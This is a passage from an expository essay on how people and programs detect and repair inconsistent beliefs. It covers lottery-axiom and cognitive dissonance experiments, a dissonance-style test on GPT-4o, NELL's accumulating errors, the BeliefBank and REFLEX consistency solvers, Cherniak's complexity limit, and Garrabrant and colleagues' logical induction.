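| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The Allais answers break branch independence, because the two problems differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay. Subjects resolved 12 of the 22 conflicts with that rule by changing their choices, as Savage did, and they never simply dropped the rule. This is encouraging for Savage, but the evidence comes from one question and a handful of people.

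The dominance result is the strangest. Dominance was the most popular rule, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to break it, since that means accepting worse odds of winning money. Yet subjects left half of these conflicts unresolved, even with an explanation on the screen. Some of them probably did not see the conflict even after being told about it, so pointing out an inconsistency does not guarantee that a person detects it.

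Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to limit the pressure on subjects to revise their choices. They did not suggest which way to resolve a conflict, and each rule was one the subject had chosen. They also included six "control" rules, each the opposite of an axiom, such as "if you pick A over B and B over C, pick C over A". About 11% of subjects selected any given control rule. When subjects resolved a conflict by either dropping the rule or changing their choices, but not both, they changed their choices 79% of the time for axioms and 36% of the time for control rules. If they had simply been obeying whatever rule was on the screen, the two figures should have been similar.

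For Independence, however, the results were similar to those for its opposite. In a follow-up with 500 people online, subjects changed their choices to fit Independence in 31% of conflicts, dropped the rule in 24%, and left 40% alone. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31%, 22% and 41%. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the weak contrast partly to less attentive participants, which is plausible. But the online revisions cannot be used as evidence that people regard violations of Independence as mistakes, because subjects changed their choices just as often to fit an absurd rule.

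Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reached a similar view after reanalysing the original data and running a new experiment with 451 people on irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the axioms. But they found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of them, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They suggested that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding axioms even when someone points them out. For the consistency axiom, the original experiment offered only seven conflicts with the opposite rule for comparison, so the lack of evidence there may simply reflect too little data.

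People therefore correct some incoherence when shown it, mostly where the rule is simple enough to check at a glance. The case for expected utility depends heavily on the independence axiom, which is not that simple to check.

### Ability and education

If people leave conflicts alone because they are hard to see, more able people might correct more of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online participants ten puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Among people who scored below average, 36% changed their choices to fit Independence and 17% dropped the rule. Among those who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%. The two groups removed the conflict about equally often (53% and 57%), but the better scorers showed no preference for keeping the rule, so greater ability did not lead people to converge on expected utility.

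It does seem to go with more consistent choices in the first place. Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each made 25 choices about how to split a budget between two accounts, knowing a fair draw would decide which one paid out. The price of putting money in each account varied from choice to choice, so a person could contradict herself by choosing split A when split B would have left money over, and later choosing B when A would have left money over.

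The researchers scored each person by how far that person's budgets would have to shrink to remove all such contradictions. A score of 1 means that some utility function fits every choice. The average was 0.88, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average. People with more education and higher incomes scored higher, as did younger people and men. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15% to 19% more household wealth, even after the researchers controlled for income and education.

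The study by Choi and colleagues is good evidence that consistency varies with education and that it may matter for how people manage their money. But the researchers never showed participants the contradictions in their choices. Better-educated people might be good at noticing and removing conflicts, or they might just make fewer mistakes when reading a graph.

### Changing an attitude to fit an action

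Leon Festinger proposed in the 1950s that people feel a conflict between their thoughts even when no experimenter points it out. He called this unpleasant state cognitive dissonance and argued that people act to reduce it. They may change one of the thoughts, add others that make the conflict seem smaller, or decide that it doesn't matter.

The classic experiment is Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Male students at Stanford spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks, such as turning pegs on a board a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then asked some of them to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for him, that the tasks were enjoyable. He paid half of these students $1 and the other half $20. Later, an interviewer asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to 5.

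Students who had not been asked to lie rated the tasks −0.45 on average, compared with −0.05 for those who had lied for $20 and 1.35 for those who had lied for $1. Each group had 20 students. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so those students could go on thinking the tasks were dull. He argued that the students paid $1 came to believe what they had said because they could not take it back and lacked a good enough reason for having lied.

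In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem offered an explanation that involves no conflict. He proposed that people often infer their own attitudes from what they do, as an observer would. Someone who sees a man praise a task for $1 will assume he liked it, and the man may reason about himself in the same way. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper (1974) found evidence for Festinger's explanation instead. They gave people an inactive pill before asking them to write an essay against their own views. Those told that the pill would make them tense did not change their attitudes afterwards, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. If they had felt no discomfort, their beliefs about the pill should have made no difference.

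The main effect has since proved less secure than textbooks suggest. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested it with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some wrote an essay against their own opinion after hearing that they could refuse, some wrote one with little choice, and some wrote freely on a neutral subject. Dissonance theory predicts that the first group's opinions will change most, because people given little choice have an excuse for what they wrote, as the students paid $20 did.

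The replication found no significant difference in attitude between people who had a choice about arguing against their own view and people who did not. Those who had a choice ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote on a neutral subject. Dissonance could explain this, but so could persuasion, because thinking of arguments for a position may make it more convincing. The result removes much of the support that this kind of experiment gave to the idea that conflicts between beliefs can be uncomfortable, though it doesn't refute the idea.

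### The same procedure on GPT-4o

Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues (2025) tried a similar procedure on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024 and has since superseded. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, they asked it to write an essay either praising or criticising Vladimir Putin, and then to evaluate him. Its evaluations shifted in the direction of the essay, and shifted much further when the prompt said it could choose which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues describe this as a functional analogue of a humanlike self, but leave open what produces it.

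The shift after the essay could have occurred without anything inside the model registering a conflict with its earlier view. A language model produces each word based on the text before it, which here included the essay, and a page praising Putin makes a favourable rating more likely to follow. One could test this by giving the model an essay written by someone else and comparing the shifts.

The effect of choice is harder to dismiss, since the model wrote an essay in both conditions. But the prompts still differed, and the human writing used to train the model includes a great deal about people who stand by what they chose to say, including many descriptions of dissonance experiments. The model may have continued the conversation as such a person would. GPT-4o showed a strong effect of choice, while the nearly 5,000 people studied by Vaidis and colleagues showed none, so the model matched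 the published theory better than people did. This would be expected if it had learned the pattern from texts about the theory, but does not establish that it did.

Even if the model did resolve a conflict, the resolution would not have lasted beyond the conversation, because the model's weights did not change. A changed rating is also not necessarily a better one. Although nothing about Putin had changed, essays taking opposite positions on him moved the model's ratings in opposite directions.

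### Accurate repairs and cheap ones

If Festinger was right, the students in his experiment with Carlsmith resolved their conflict inaccurately. The pegs were as dull for them as for everyone else. They could have correctly concluded that they had lied for a dollar, but revising a vague opinion about the pegs was less painful, and nobody could check it.

Accuracy is harder to judge in the lottery experiments, because no outside fact settles whether a person should prefer a sure million. But there is some evidence that effort mattered there too. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, subjects could keep a conflict by doing nothing, and they left 31% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity for a rule and 40% at the last. This difference could be chance. In another version, which charged subjects $1 to make a decision themselves instead of leaving it to a rule, they had more conflicts to deal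 with, and the share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%. Tiredness explains this rise better than a growing conviction that the conflicts were harmless.

The online version made it easy for participants to let the rule determine their choices. Those who did so first clicked after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had changed them all to follow it. This may be a sensible use of a rule, since the person defers to it only where they had no strong view. It may also be a way to stop thinking about a difficult question. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the timings could equally reflect a stronger preference for the rule, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

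An easy way to remove a conflict can also be a good one. Savage changed one answer and kept the preference he was surer of, as a careful person normally would. But the belief or preference a person finds easiest to give up may not be the one with the least evidence behind it. Although none of these experiments directly compares the two, together they give little reason to expect that people who remove a conflict will do so in the way that leaves them most accurate.

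The philosopher David Lewis describes a repair to inconsistent beliefs that was accurate but not the smallest available. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalls once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railway would differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so all three could not be true.

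Lewis could have restored consistency by giving up any one of his three beliefs. Instead, he kept the belief that the street and the railway were parallel and changed the other two, deciding that both ran roughly northeast–southwest, which is about right. If he had followed a rule of changing as few beliefs as possible, his beliefs would have become consistent but would still have been wrong.

### Beliefs kept apart

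Lewis told the story to explain how he could have held the three beliefs without noticing that they conflicted. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, yet he did not believe everything. He proposed that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's direction, and both contained his belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent. He believed whatever was true according to at least one fragment, but no fragment contained all three beliefs, so he never believed the contradiction.

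This changes which conclusions he could draw. A person with a single body of beliefs who accepts P and accepts Q can combine them into "P and Q", but a person with fragmented beliefs can do so only if some fragment contains both. Lewis could have reasoned from the first fragment that the railway ran east–west, since it was parallel to the street, and from the second that the street ran north–south. He might have given one answer to a friend who asked about the railway while they were walking down Nassau Street and another to a friend who asked at the station, and neither answer would have felt like a mistake to him.

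Lewis's account describes how such beliefs behave and does not require the separate memory stores that Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose. Fragments might persist simply because the mind never uses them together. One reason a mind would not look for the conflict on its own is that checking every combination of beliefs takes so much computation.

The experiments on revision provide limited evidence about self-correction, because someone else found the conflict, explained it and asked MacCrimmon's business people and Nielsen and Rehbeck's students to reconsider. Lewis needed no such help. He reports that his beliefs changed as soon as he considered the three together, but he does not say how long he had held them before that.

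## NELL, a program that checked its beliefs against one another

David Lewis could hold three conflicting beliefs about a street and a railway because he never considered them together. A program can avoid this by recording all its beliefs in one place, with the reasons for each. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that kept such a record for a second program, which did the reasoning.

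Suppose the record contains three beliefs about a library.

| Belief | Reason |
|---|---|
| The library is open today | Assumed, because nothing suggests that it is closed |
| Anna can return her book today | The library is open today |
| The library door is locked | Anna tried it |

The reasoning program reports that the library can't be open if its door is locked. Doyle's system then traces the reasons for both beliefs back until it reaches an assumption. It keeps the belief that the door is locked, which rests on an observation, and withdraws the belief that the library is open, which rests on an assumption. It also withdraws the belief that Anna can return her book, because it had no other reason for that belief. If Anna then finds a book drop outside, the system has a new reason to believe she can return her book, so it restores that belief.

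Doyle's system does not accept circular reasons. If the only reason to believe A is B, and the only reason to believe B is A, the system withdraws both.

The system removes conflicts well, but it relies on the reasoning program to detect them. It also assumes that observations are correct. If Anna pushed a door that she should have pulled, the library is open after all, and the system has given up a true belief because of a mistaken observation.

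### How NELL accepted a belief

In January 2010, a team led by Tom Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that had to form its own beliefs by reading the web. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first version.

The researchers gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and scientists, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for, with 10 to 15 examples of each. They also told it which categories exclude each other. For instance, nothing can be both an athlete and a city.

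NELL then worked in rounds, with separate components proposing new facts in each. One searched 2 billion sentences for phrases that tended to surround known members of a category. Another looked on web pages for lists and tables that included known members. A third examined the form of a name. Moral Machines' *Machine Learning Project at Carnegie Mellon* (2010), a blog post that reprints part of a New York Times report, gives the example of Pikes Peak. The capital letters and the final word "Peak" suggest a mountain, and so do sentences like "I climbed Pikes Peak". A fourth component learned rules about relations, such as the rule that a team that has won the Stanley Cup plays in the National Hockey League.

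Each proposal had a probability. If c of the phrases that NELL had learned for a category pointed to a new member, the phrase component gave it a probability of

1 − 0.5^c.

One phrase therefore gave 0.5, two gave 0.75, three gave 0.875 and four gave about 0.94. NELL accepted a proposal if one component gave it more than 0.9, or if several components made the same proposal with less confidence. So a fact proposed only by the phrase component needed at least four phrases to be accepted, but fewer could be enough if another component also proposed it.

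Before accepting a fact, NELL checked it against the category rules. It would not classify something as a city if it had already classified it as an athlete. It also checked that both parts of a relation were of the right type. For example, only an athlete could play for a team. It then retrained its components on the enlarged set of beliefs and began the next round.

NELL kept a record of the evidence for each belief, as Doyle's system did, but its first version never withdrew a belief once it had accepted it. The category rules could only block new beliefs, so when two beliefs conflicted, NELL kept the one it had accepted first. The first version also stored phrases rather than the things they name. "Kobe" is both a city in Japan and a basketball player, but NELL could have accepted only one of these, and would then have treated the other as a mistake.

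### Sixty-seven days of reading

NELL completed 66 rounds in 67 days and accepted 242,453 beliefs. To estimate its precision, the share of accepted beliefs that were true, Carlson and colleagues had people judge 100 randomly chosen beliefs from each third of the run. The last column below is the estimated error rate multiplied by the number of beliefs.

| Rounds | Beliefs accepted | Estimated precision | False beliefs (approx.) |
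|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

Precision over the whole run was about 74%. An estimate from a sample of 100 can easily be off by several percentage points, but that error is too small to explain a fall from 90% to 57%.

Part of the fall came from the task getting harder. In its early rounds, NELL found the facts that web pages state most often, which left the more obscure ones for later. But Carlson and colleagues also say that training on its earlier mistakes led NELL to make more.

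The decline varied widely between categories. In samples of 25, NELL's beliefs about scientists and record labels were almost all correct throughout the run. For card games, its precision fell from 40% to 20% and then to 0%, while the number of new beliefs rose from 552 in the middle third to 2,472 in the last. Web spam about casinos had led NELL to accept phrases such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as card games. The category rules were little help here, because they relied on conflicts between categories and a meaningless phrase doesn't belong to any other category.

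During this run, people corrected NELL only by approving or rejecting the rules that its fourth component proposed, which took a few minutes every ten rounds. They approved 92% of the rules. With one of the rejected rules, NELL would have inferred that any blog it also listed as a media company was a New York newspaper.

According to Moral Machines, the researchers noticed after six months that NELL was much less accurate on about a quarter of its categories and relations. From June 2010, they spent about five minutes every two weeks correcting obvious errors in each category and relation, which comes to about 15 hours for the original 178. By October, NELL had 390,000 facts with an estimated accuracy of 87%, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself* (2010). Human correction probably accounts for some of this improvement.

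Later versions of NELL could delete beliefs that had lost support. By July 2017, NELL had about 117 million beliefs, but only 3.81 million of them were held with high confidence. Tests on 31 categories and relations showed that its reading had grown more accurate over the years. But people had kept correcting it, submitting 85,088 reports of false beliefs in its first 802 rounds, so the improvement can't be credited to NELL's own checks alone.

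### Internet cookies as baked goods

NELL's best-known error began in its category for baked goods. At first, NELL was good at recognising pies, breads, cakes and cookies. Then the component that examined the form of names classified "Internet cookies", the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, as baked goods.

NELL classified the cookies in the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies" as baked goods. It therefore treated "I deleted my" as a phrase that comes before baked goods, and when it read "I deleted my files", it concluded that files were probably baked goods too. "It started this whole avalanche of mistakes," Mitchell told the New York Times.

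The errors could continue without NELL's own checks showing a problem. Once "files" was in the category, NELL had two supposed baked goods that people delete, which made the phrase look more reliable. The phrase could then bring in emails or photos, each making it look more reliable still. If NELL also learned that people back up their files, it would have a second phrase that supported the same classifications.

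The category rules could have stopped this only if NELL had already put "files" in a category that excludes baked goods. A category for computer files with a few good examples might have been enough. NELL was generally more accurate where it had competing categories to learn. Years later, it still did badly at identifying machine learning authors, partly because it had no category for authors in other branches of computer science.

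Doyle's system would have handled the cleanup better. Once someone had corrected the mistake that Internet cookies were baked goods, it would also have withdrawn "files" if the only reason for "files" traced back to the cookies. But like NELL, it would still have needed someone to correct the mistake about cookies. Mitchell found that mistake by looking through the category, corrected it and restarted NELL's learning there.

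### When agreement is evidence

NELL's designers knew errors could build up in this way, and they expected the separate components to catch them. If two components are each wrong about 10% of proposals, for unrelated reasons, they will both be wrong about the same proposal only 1% of the time, so their agreement is strong evidence that a proposal is correct.

Carlson and colleagues describe a related case in which this failed. NELL correctly believed that cookies were baked goods. From this belief, the phrase component learned "X are enabled in", which web pages use about browser cookies, and proposed that "persistent cookies" were baked goods. The component that looked at names agreed, because it had learned from the same belief that phrases ending in "cookies" usually name baked goods. NELL accepted the proposal because it had two sources, but both had made the same mistake about an ambiguous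 word. If two components are each wrong 10% of the time and always for the same reason, they are both wrong 10% of the time, so checking one against the other doesn't catch any errors.

NELL's researchers later worked out when a program can use agreement to measure its own accuracy. Suppose that three components answer the same yes-or-no questions, that each is right more than half the time, and that their errors are independent. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that they are right. Components 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

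a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which rearranges to

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include component 1, and dividing by the equation for the pair that doesn't, gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

For example, if the agreement rates a₁₂, a₁₃ and a₂₃ are 74%, 66% and 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and the program can calculate, without being given any correct answers, that component 1 is right 90% of the time.

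The result depends heavily on the components being independent. If all three copy one source, they always agree, and the formula rates each of them as perfect even if the source is wrong about everything. NELL's components were close enough to independent for a modified version of the method to work well on 15 categories, with estimates that were off by less than one percentage point on average. But an average can hide particular errors that the components share. For example, NELL came to believe that phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", name positions in a sports team. Most of them don't, and NELL had no easy way to discover this.

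### Consistency checkers for language models

Language models also learn from web text, but they don't keep a list of beliefs that a program could check. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues tried to add one in *BeliefBank* (2021). They asked a small language model thousands of yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. A separate program then compared the answers with 2,612 rules, such as "a dog has a tail" and "a bird is not a fish".

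This program, known as a solver, reduces the conflicts by looking for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for changing an answer is the model's confidence in it, and the penalty for breaking a rule is the rule's weight. One of their examples is a model that classifies a pine as a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence in these answers is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and there are two rules, each with a weight of 1, that trees are plants and that no plant is a vertebrate. Keeping all three answers breaks the second rule, for a penalty of 1. Changing the plant answer adds a penalty of 0.9 and also requires either breaking the first rule or changing the tree answer, for a total of at least 1.8. Changing only the vertebrate answer has the lowest penalty, 0.8, so the solver does that.

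The answers satisfied 72.5% of the applicable rules before the solver ran and 96.0% afterwards. Accuracy also rose, from 69.3 to 85.8 on a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both missing true statements and accepting false ones. It reached 86.6 when the system also gave the model relevant earlier answers before each new question.

These gains are large, but much of the knowledge behind them came from people, who had selected the rules and checked that they were true. The model rarely missed a true statement, but it accepted many false ones, including "A poodle is a bathroom". Rules about which categories exclude each other are well suited to catching such errors. The test also favoured the solver. People labelled some of the statements as true or false, and Kassner and colleagues derived the other labels using the same rules that the solver enforced, so a system that followed the rules was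 bound to agree with much of the answer key.

Even with good rules, the solver sometimes replaced a true belief with a false one. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. But rats have tails and catch mice, and under several weak rules these facts counted as evidence that a rat is a cat. Together the weak rules outweighed the strong rule against it, so the solver reversed the model's answer. The reminders could also spread errors. After the model wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, a reminder of this answer led it to answer that a poodle is not a dog. Corrections spread in the same way. When a person fixed about six false beliefs early in a run, final accuracy rose by two points more than those fixes accounted for.

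Two years later, much of the same team removed the need for rules written by people. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system in which the model generates its own rules. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, the model gives reasons why the answer might be true, then reasons for those reasons. It then judges whether each statement is true and whether each step is valid. As before, a solver finds the way to reduce the conflicts with the lowest total penalty. The team tested REFLEX on three sets of questions, mostly about elementary science.

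| Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. The comparison with BeliefBank is loose, because the two systems used different models and questions. But it fits the view that BeliefBank became more accurate because people had given it true rules, not because consistency itself improves accuracy.

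Some individual answers did improve. The model answered that heating ice does not leave a puddle, although it also answered that heating ice melts it and that melting ice leaves a puddle. The solver correctly reversed the first answer. In both projects, though, the solver changed only a list of the model's answers. The language model itself stayed the same, and without the solver it would still have given the wrong answer about the puddle.

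Other answers got worse. One question asked which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, and the model correctly rejected river deltas. But it also believed strongly that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water, both of which are false. Together, these beliefs imply that deltas could always provide fresh water. The model was less sure of its correct answer than of the two false beliefs, so the smallest change that removed the contradiction was to give up the correct answer.

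## Logical inductors, reasoners proved to become consistent

BeliefBank's solver could handle thousands of answers partly because each of its rules linked only two answers about the same animal or plant. In general, a group of beliefs of any size can be inconsistent, and a mind with 1,000 beliefs has about 10^301 groups to check.

### Cherniak's 138 beliefs

One way to test whether a set of beliefs can all be true is to list every combination of true and false in a table. For n independent beliefs, the table has 2^n lines. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that could check each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. He found that it could not finish the table for 138 independent beliefs in 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe.

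The arithmetic is short:

- A proton is roughly 10^−15 metres across, so light crosses it in about 3.3 × 10^−24 seconds.
- Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10^17 seconds.
- Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 1.9 × 10^41 lines.
- A table for 137 beliefs has 1.7 × 10^41 lines, which just fits. A table for 138 has 3.5 × 10^41, which doesn't.

More accurate figures for the proton's width and the universe's age barely change the result. With a proton 1.7 times as wide and a universe 13.8 billion years old, the computer fails at 136 beliefs.

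Cherniak's computer uses the slowest method, though. Modern solvers skip most of the table and can often handle far more than 138 statements. But nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists because they think P differs from NP, a conjecture that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes is still unproved. Updating probabilities on new evidence by Bayes' rule is at least as hard in general. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that approximate updating still works better than ignoring uncertainty. However, approximate updating doesn't guarantee consistency.

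Cherniak concluded that rationality can't require full consistency. He had already argued for a theory of "minimal, as opposed to ideal, rationality" in a 1983 paper on human memory. A minimally rational agent removes some but not all of its inconsistencies. *The Universality of Logic* objects that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities, so no theory can class those as too difficult. Both views could be right if every rational mind can see that "it is raining" conflicts with "it is not raining", but every finite mind misses some conflicts spread across a hundred beliefs.

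Arithmetic is harder because its sentences make claims about infinitely many numbers, which no table can cover. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examined several ways of giving these sentences consistent probabilities. None produced probabilities that a program could calculate.

To see why, suppose that a program could calculate such probabilities and gave every theorem a probability of 1. It could then go through the sentences in order and accept each one or its denial, choosing one that had a positive probability together with everything already accepted. At least one always would, because the two joint probabilities add up to the probability of everything already accepted, which is positive. The program would settle every question in arithmetic without contradicting the axioms or itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by the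 logician J. B. Rosser, shows that no program can do this.

### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proved in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a program can get closer to full consistency over time, even if it can't be fully consistent on any given day. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI alignment.

Garrabrant and colleagues studied uncertainty that thinking alone can remove, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is even, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, and a consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who is unsure because they haven't done the calculation therefore breaks the rules of probability, and a bookmaker who has done it can run a Dutch book against them. Garrabrant and colleagues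 weakened the requirement so that a reasoner has to be safe only from bookmakers who work quickly.

Their setting has three parts.

- A deductive process publishes theorems over time. For example, on day n it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- The reasoner posts a price for every claim φ on each day n, written P_n(φ). A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 0.7. The reasoner has to buy and sell at its posted prices.
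- Traders are programs that look at the prices and place orders. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^5. A trader that needed 2^n steps would not qualify.

On day n, a trader's holdings have a value in each possible world that the theorems published so far haven't ruled out. The trader exploits the reasoner if, over all days, these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit.

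The limit on losses rules out some traders that always profit. For example, a trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It makes money every time, but only by risking more and more, so it doesn't count as exploiting the reasoner.

### A claim and its denial

Suppose that on the first day the reasoner prices "the 87,653rd digit of π is even" at 70 cents and its denial at 50 cents. Like the bookmaker who sold the rain forecaster his two tickets, a trader that sells one share of each makes 20 cents without knowing anything about π. The next few days might go like this.

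| Day | Price of claim | Price of denial | Sum | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.70 | $0.50 | $1.20 | 20 cents |
| 2 | $0.65 | $0.45 | $1.10 | 10 cents |
| 3 | $0.62 | $0.41 | $1.03 | 3 cents |
| 4 | $0.60 | $0.40 | $1.00 | nothing |

The trader has made 33 cents, which the definition allows. A logical inductor can't let the sum go back to $1.01 or more infinitely often, because the trader would make at least a cent each time, at no risk, and its profits would have no limit. A similar trader buys both shares whenever they cost less than $1 together. The two traders force the sum towards $1.

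This correction needs no theorem or outside information, so it is a very pure form of intrinsic self-correction. But it is limited, because prices of 60 and 40 cents would satisfy both traders, and so would 10 and 90. Moving either price closer to the truth requires a trader with some knowledge of digits.

Other traders look for other patterns. If the reasoner priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for large n, a trader could sell those shares and make money on average, since about one digit in ten is a 7. An inductor's prices for these claims approach 10 cents, as long as no efficient program can predict the digits better. So each trader detects one kind of mistake, and no part of the system has to compare every belief with every other.

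### Finding prices that no trader can beat

The inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct contains a list of all efficient traders. It computes in advance what they would do, so it can correct a price before losing money on it.

Each day, the algorithm adds another trader from the list to a single large firm. It limits how much each trader can lose and gives less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the firm's orders for day n would gain at most 2^−n dollars in any possible world. The firm's total gain therefore never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any efficient trader could make unlimited profits from these prices, the firm would too, since it carries out a fixed fraction of that trader's orders. Because the firm can't gain more than $1, no efficient trader can make unlimited profits.

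The search would fail if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling as the price rose. For example, the sentence "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" is true and worth $1 if it costs less than 50 cents, and otherwise false and worth nothing. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would profit whatever price the reasoner posted.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a result in topology, extends this to many claims at once. An inductor's prices for a series of sentences like this one approach 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 cents they will fall on.

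### What Garrabrant and colleagues proved

The main theorems all assume that the axioms are consistent, that a program can list them, and that the deductive process eventually rules out every possibility the axioms rule out.

Under these assumptions, every price settles down. For each claim φ, the limit

P_∞(φ) = lim P_n(φ) as n → ∞

exists. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60, over and over, and never own more than one share. So an inductor can't alternate for ever between two repairs, as the agent with circular fruit preferences could.

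The limiting prices are also coherent:

- if the axioms prove φ, then P_∞(φ) = 1
- if the axioms disprove φ, then P_∞(φ) = 0
- if the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ).

On their own, these two theorems would not be very impressive. A program could price every claim at $0 and raise the price to $1 when a proof appeared. In the limit it would price every theorem at $1, but it would learn nothing about a claim before its proof appeared.

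The theorem on timely learning shows that inductors do better. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on be a series of claims that an efficient program can write out, and suppose that the axioms prove every one of them. Then

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞.

For large enough n, the inductor is nearly certain of the nth claim by day n, even if a proof of that claim won't appear for another million years. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them. Once Hardy had verified enough of these results, he could believe the next one before he had a proof.

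Suppose, for instance, that a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this in general. Running the program on n would prove it for that n, but might take 2^n days. The inductor still comes to expect, by day n, that the nth output will be 0, 1 or 2. A related theorem shows that the sum of the three outputs' prices on day n approaches $1 as n grows, although the inductor may not know which output is correct. It can therefore remove a conflict among its beliefs long before it can find out which of them is true.

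Both results apply only to a series of claims that an efficient program can write out. They give no guarantee for a claim that belongs to no such pattern, or for one that only a slow program could pick out.

The last main theorem concerns the inductor's trust in its own later beliefs. Very roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

Conditional on later giving a claim a probability above 95%, an inductor already gives the claim a probability of about 95% or more. By a companion theorem, its current probability for a claim approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to give later. If it expects to give a claim either 90% or 50% next month, with equal chances, its probability today should be close to 70%. Both theorems require axioms that can describe computations, so that there are sentences about the inductor's own probabilities, and an inductor that can work out fairly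 quickly which later day is meant.

NELL also relied on its own beliefs, which spread its mistakes. An inductor has better grounds for trusting itself, because its later prices will reflect more theorems and resist exploitation by more traders. It makes an exception for paradoxes. If a sentence states that its own later price will be below 50 cents, the inductor doesn't trust a later price of 50 cents or more, because that price would make the sentence false.

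### Consistent, but with what?

An inductor becomes consistent with whatever axioms it starts from, and consistent axioms can be false. Gödel showed that if the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, they remain consistent when we add the false claim that they contain a contradiction. An inductor working from this enlarged set would satisfy all the theorems above and still become certain of a falsehood. Its traders would never correct the mistake, because they are judged only by worlds in which the axioms are true.

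With true axioms, the inductor does become certain of every theorem. But some claims are undecidable, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor disprove them, and an inductor never becomes certain of these either way. For an undecidable φ,

0 < P_∞(φ) < 1.

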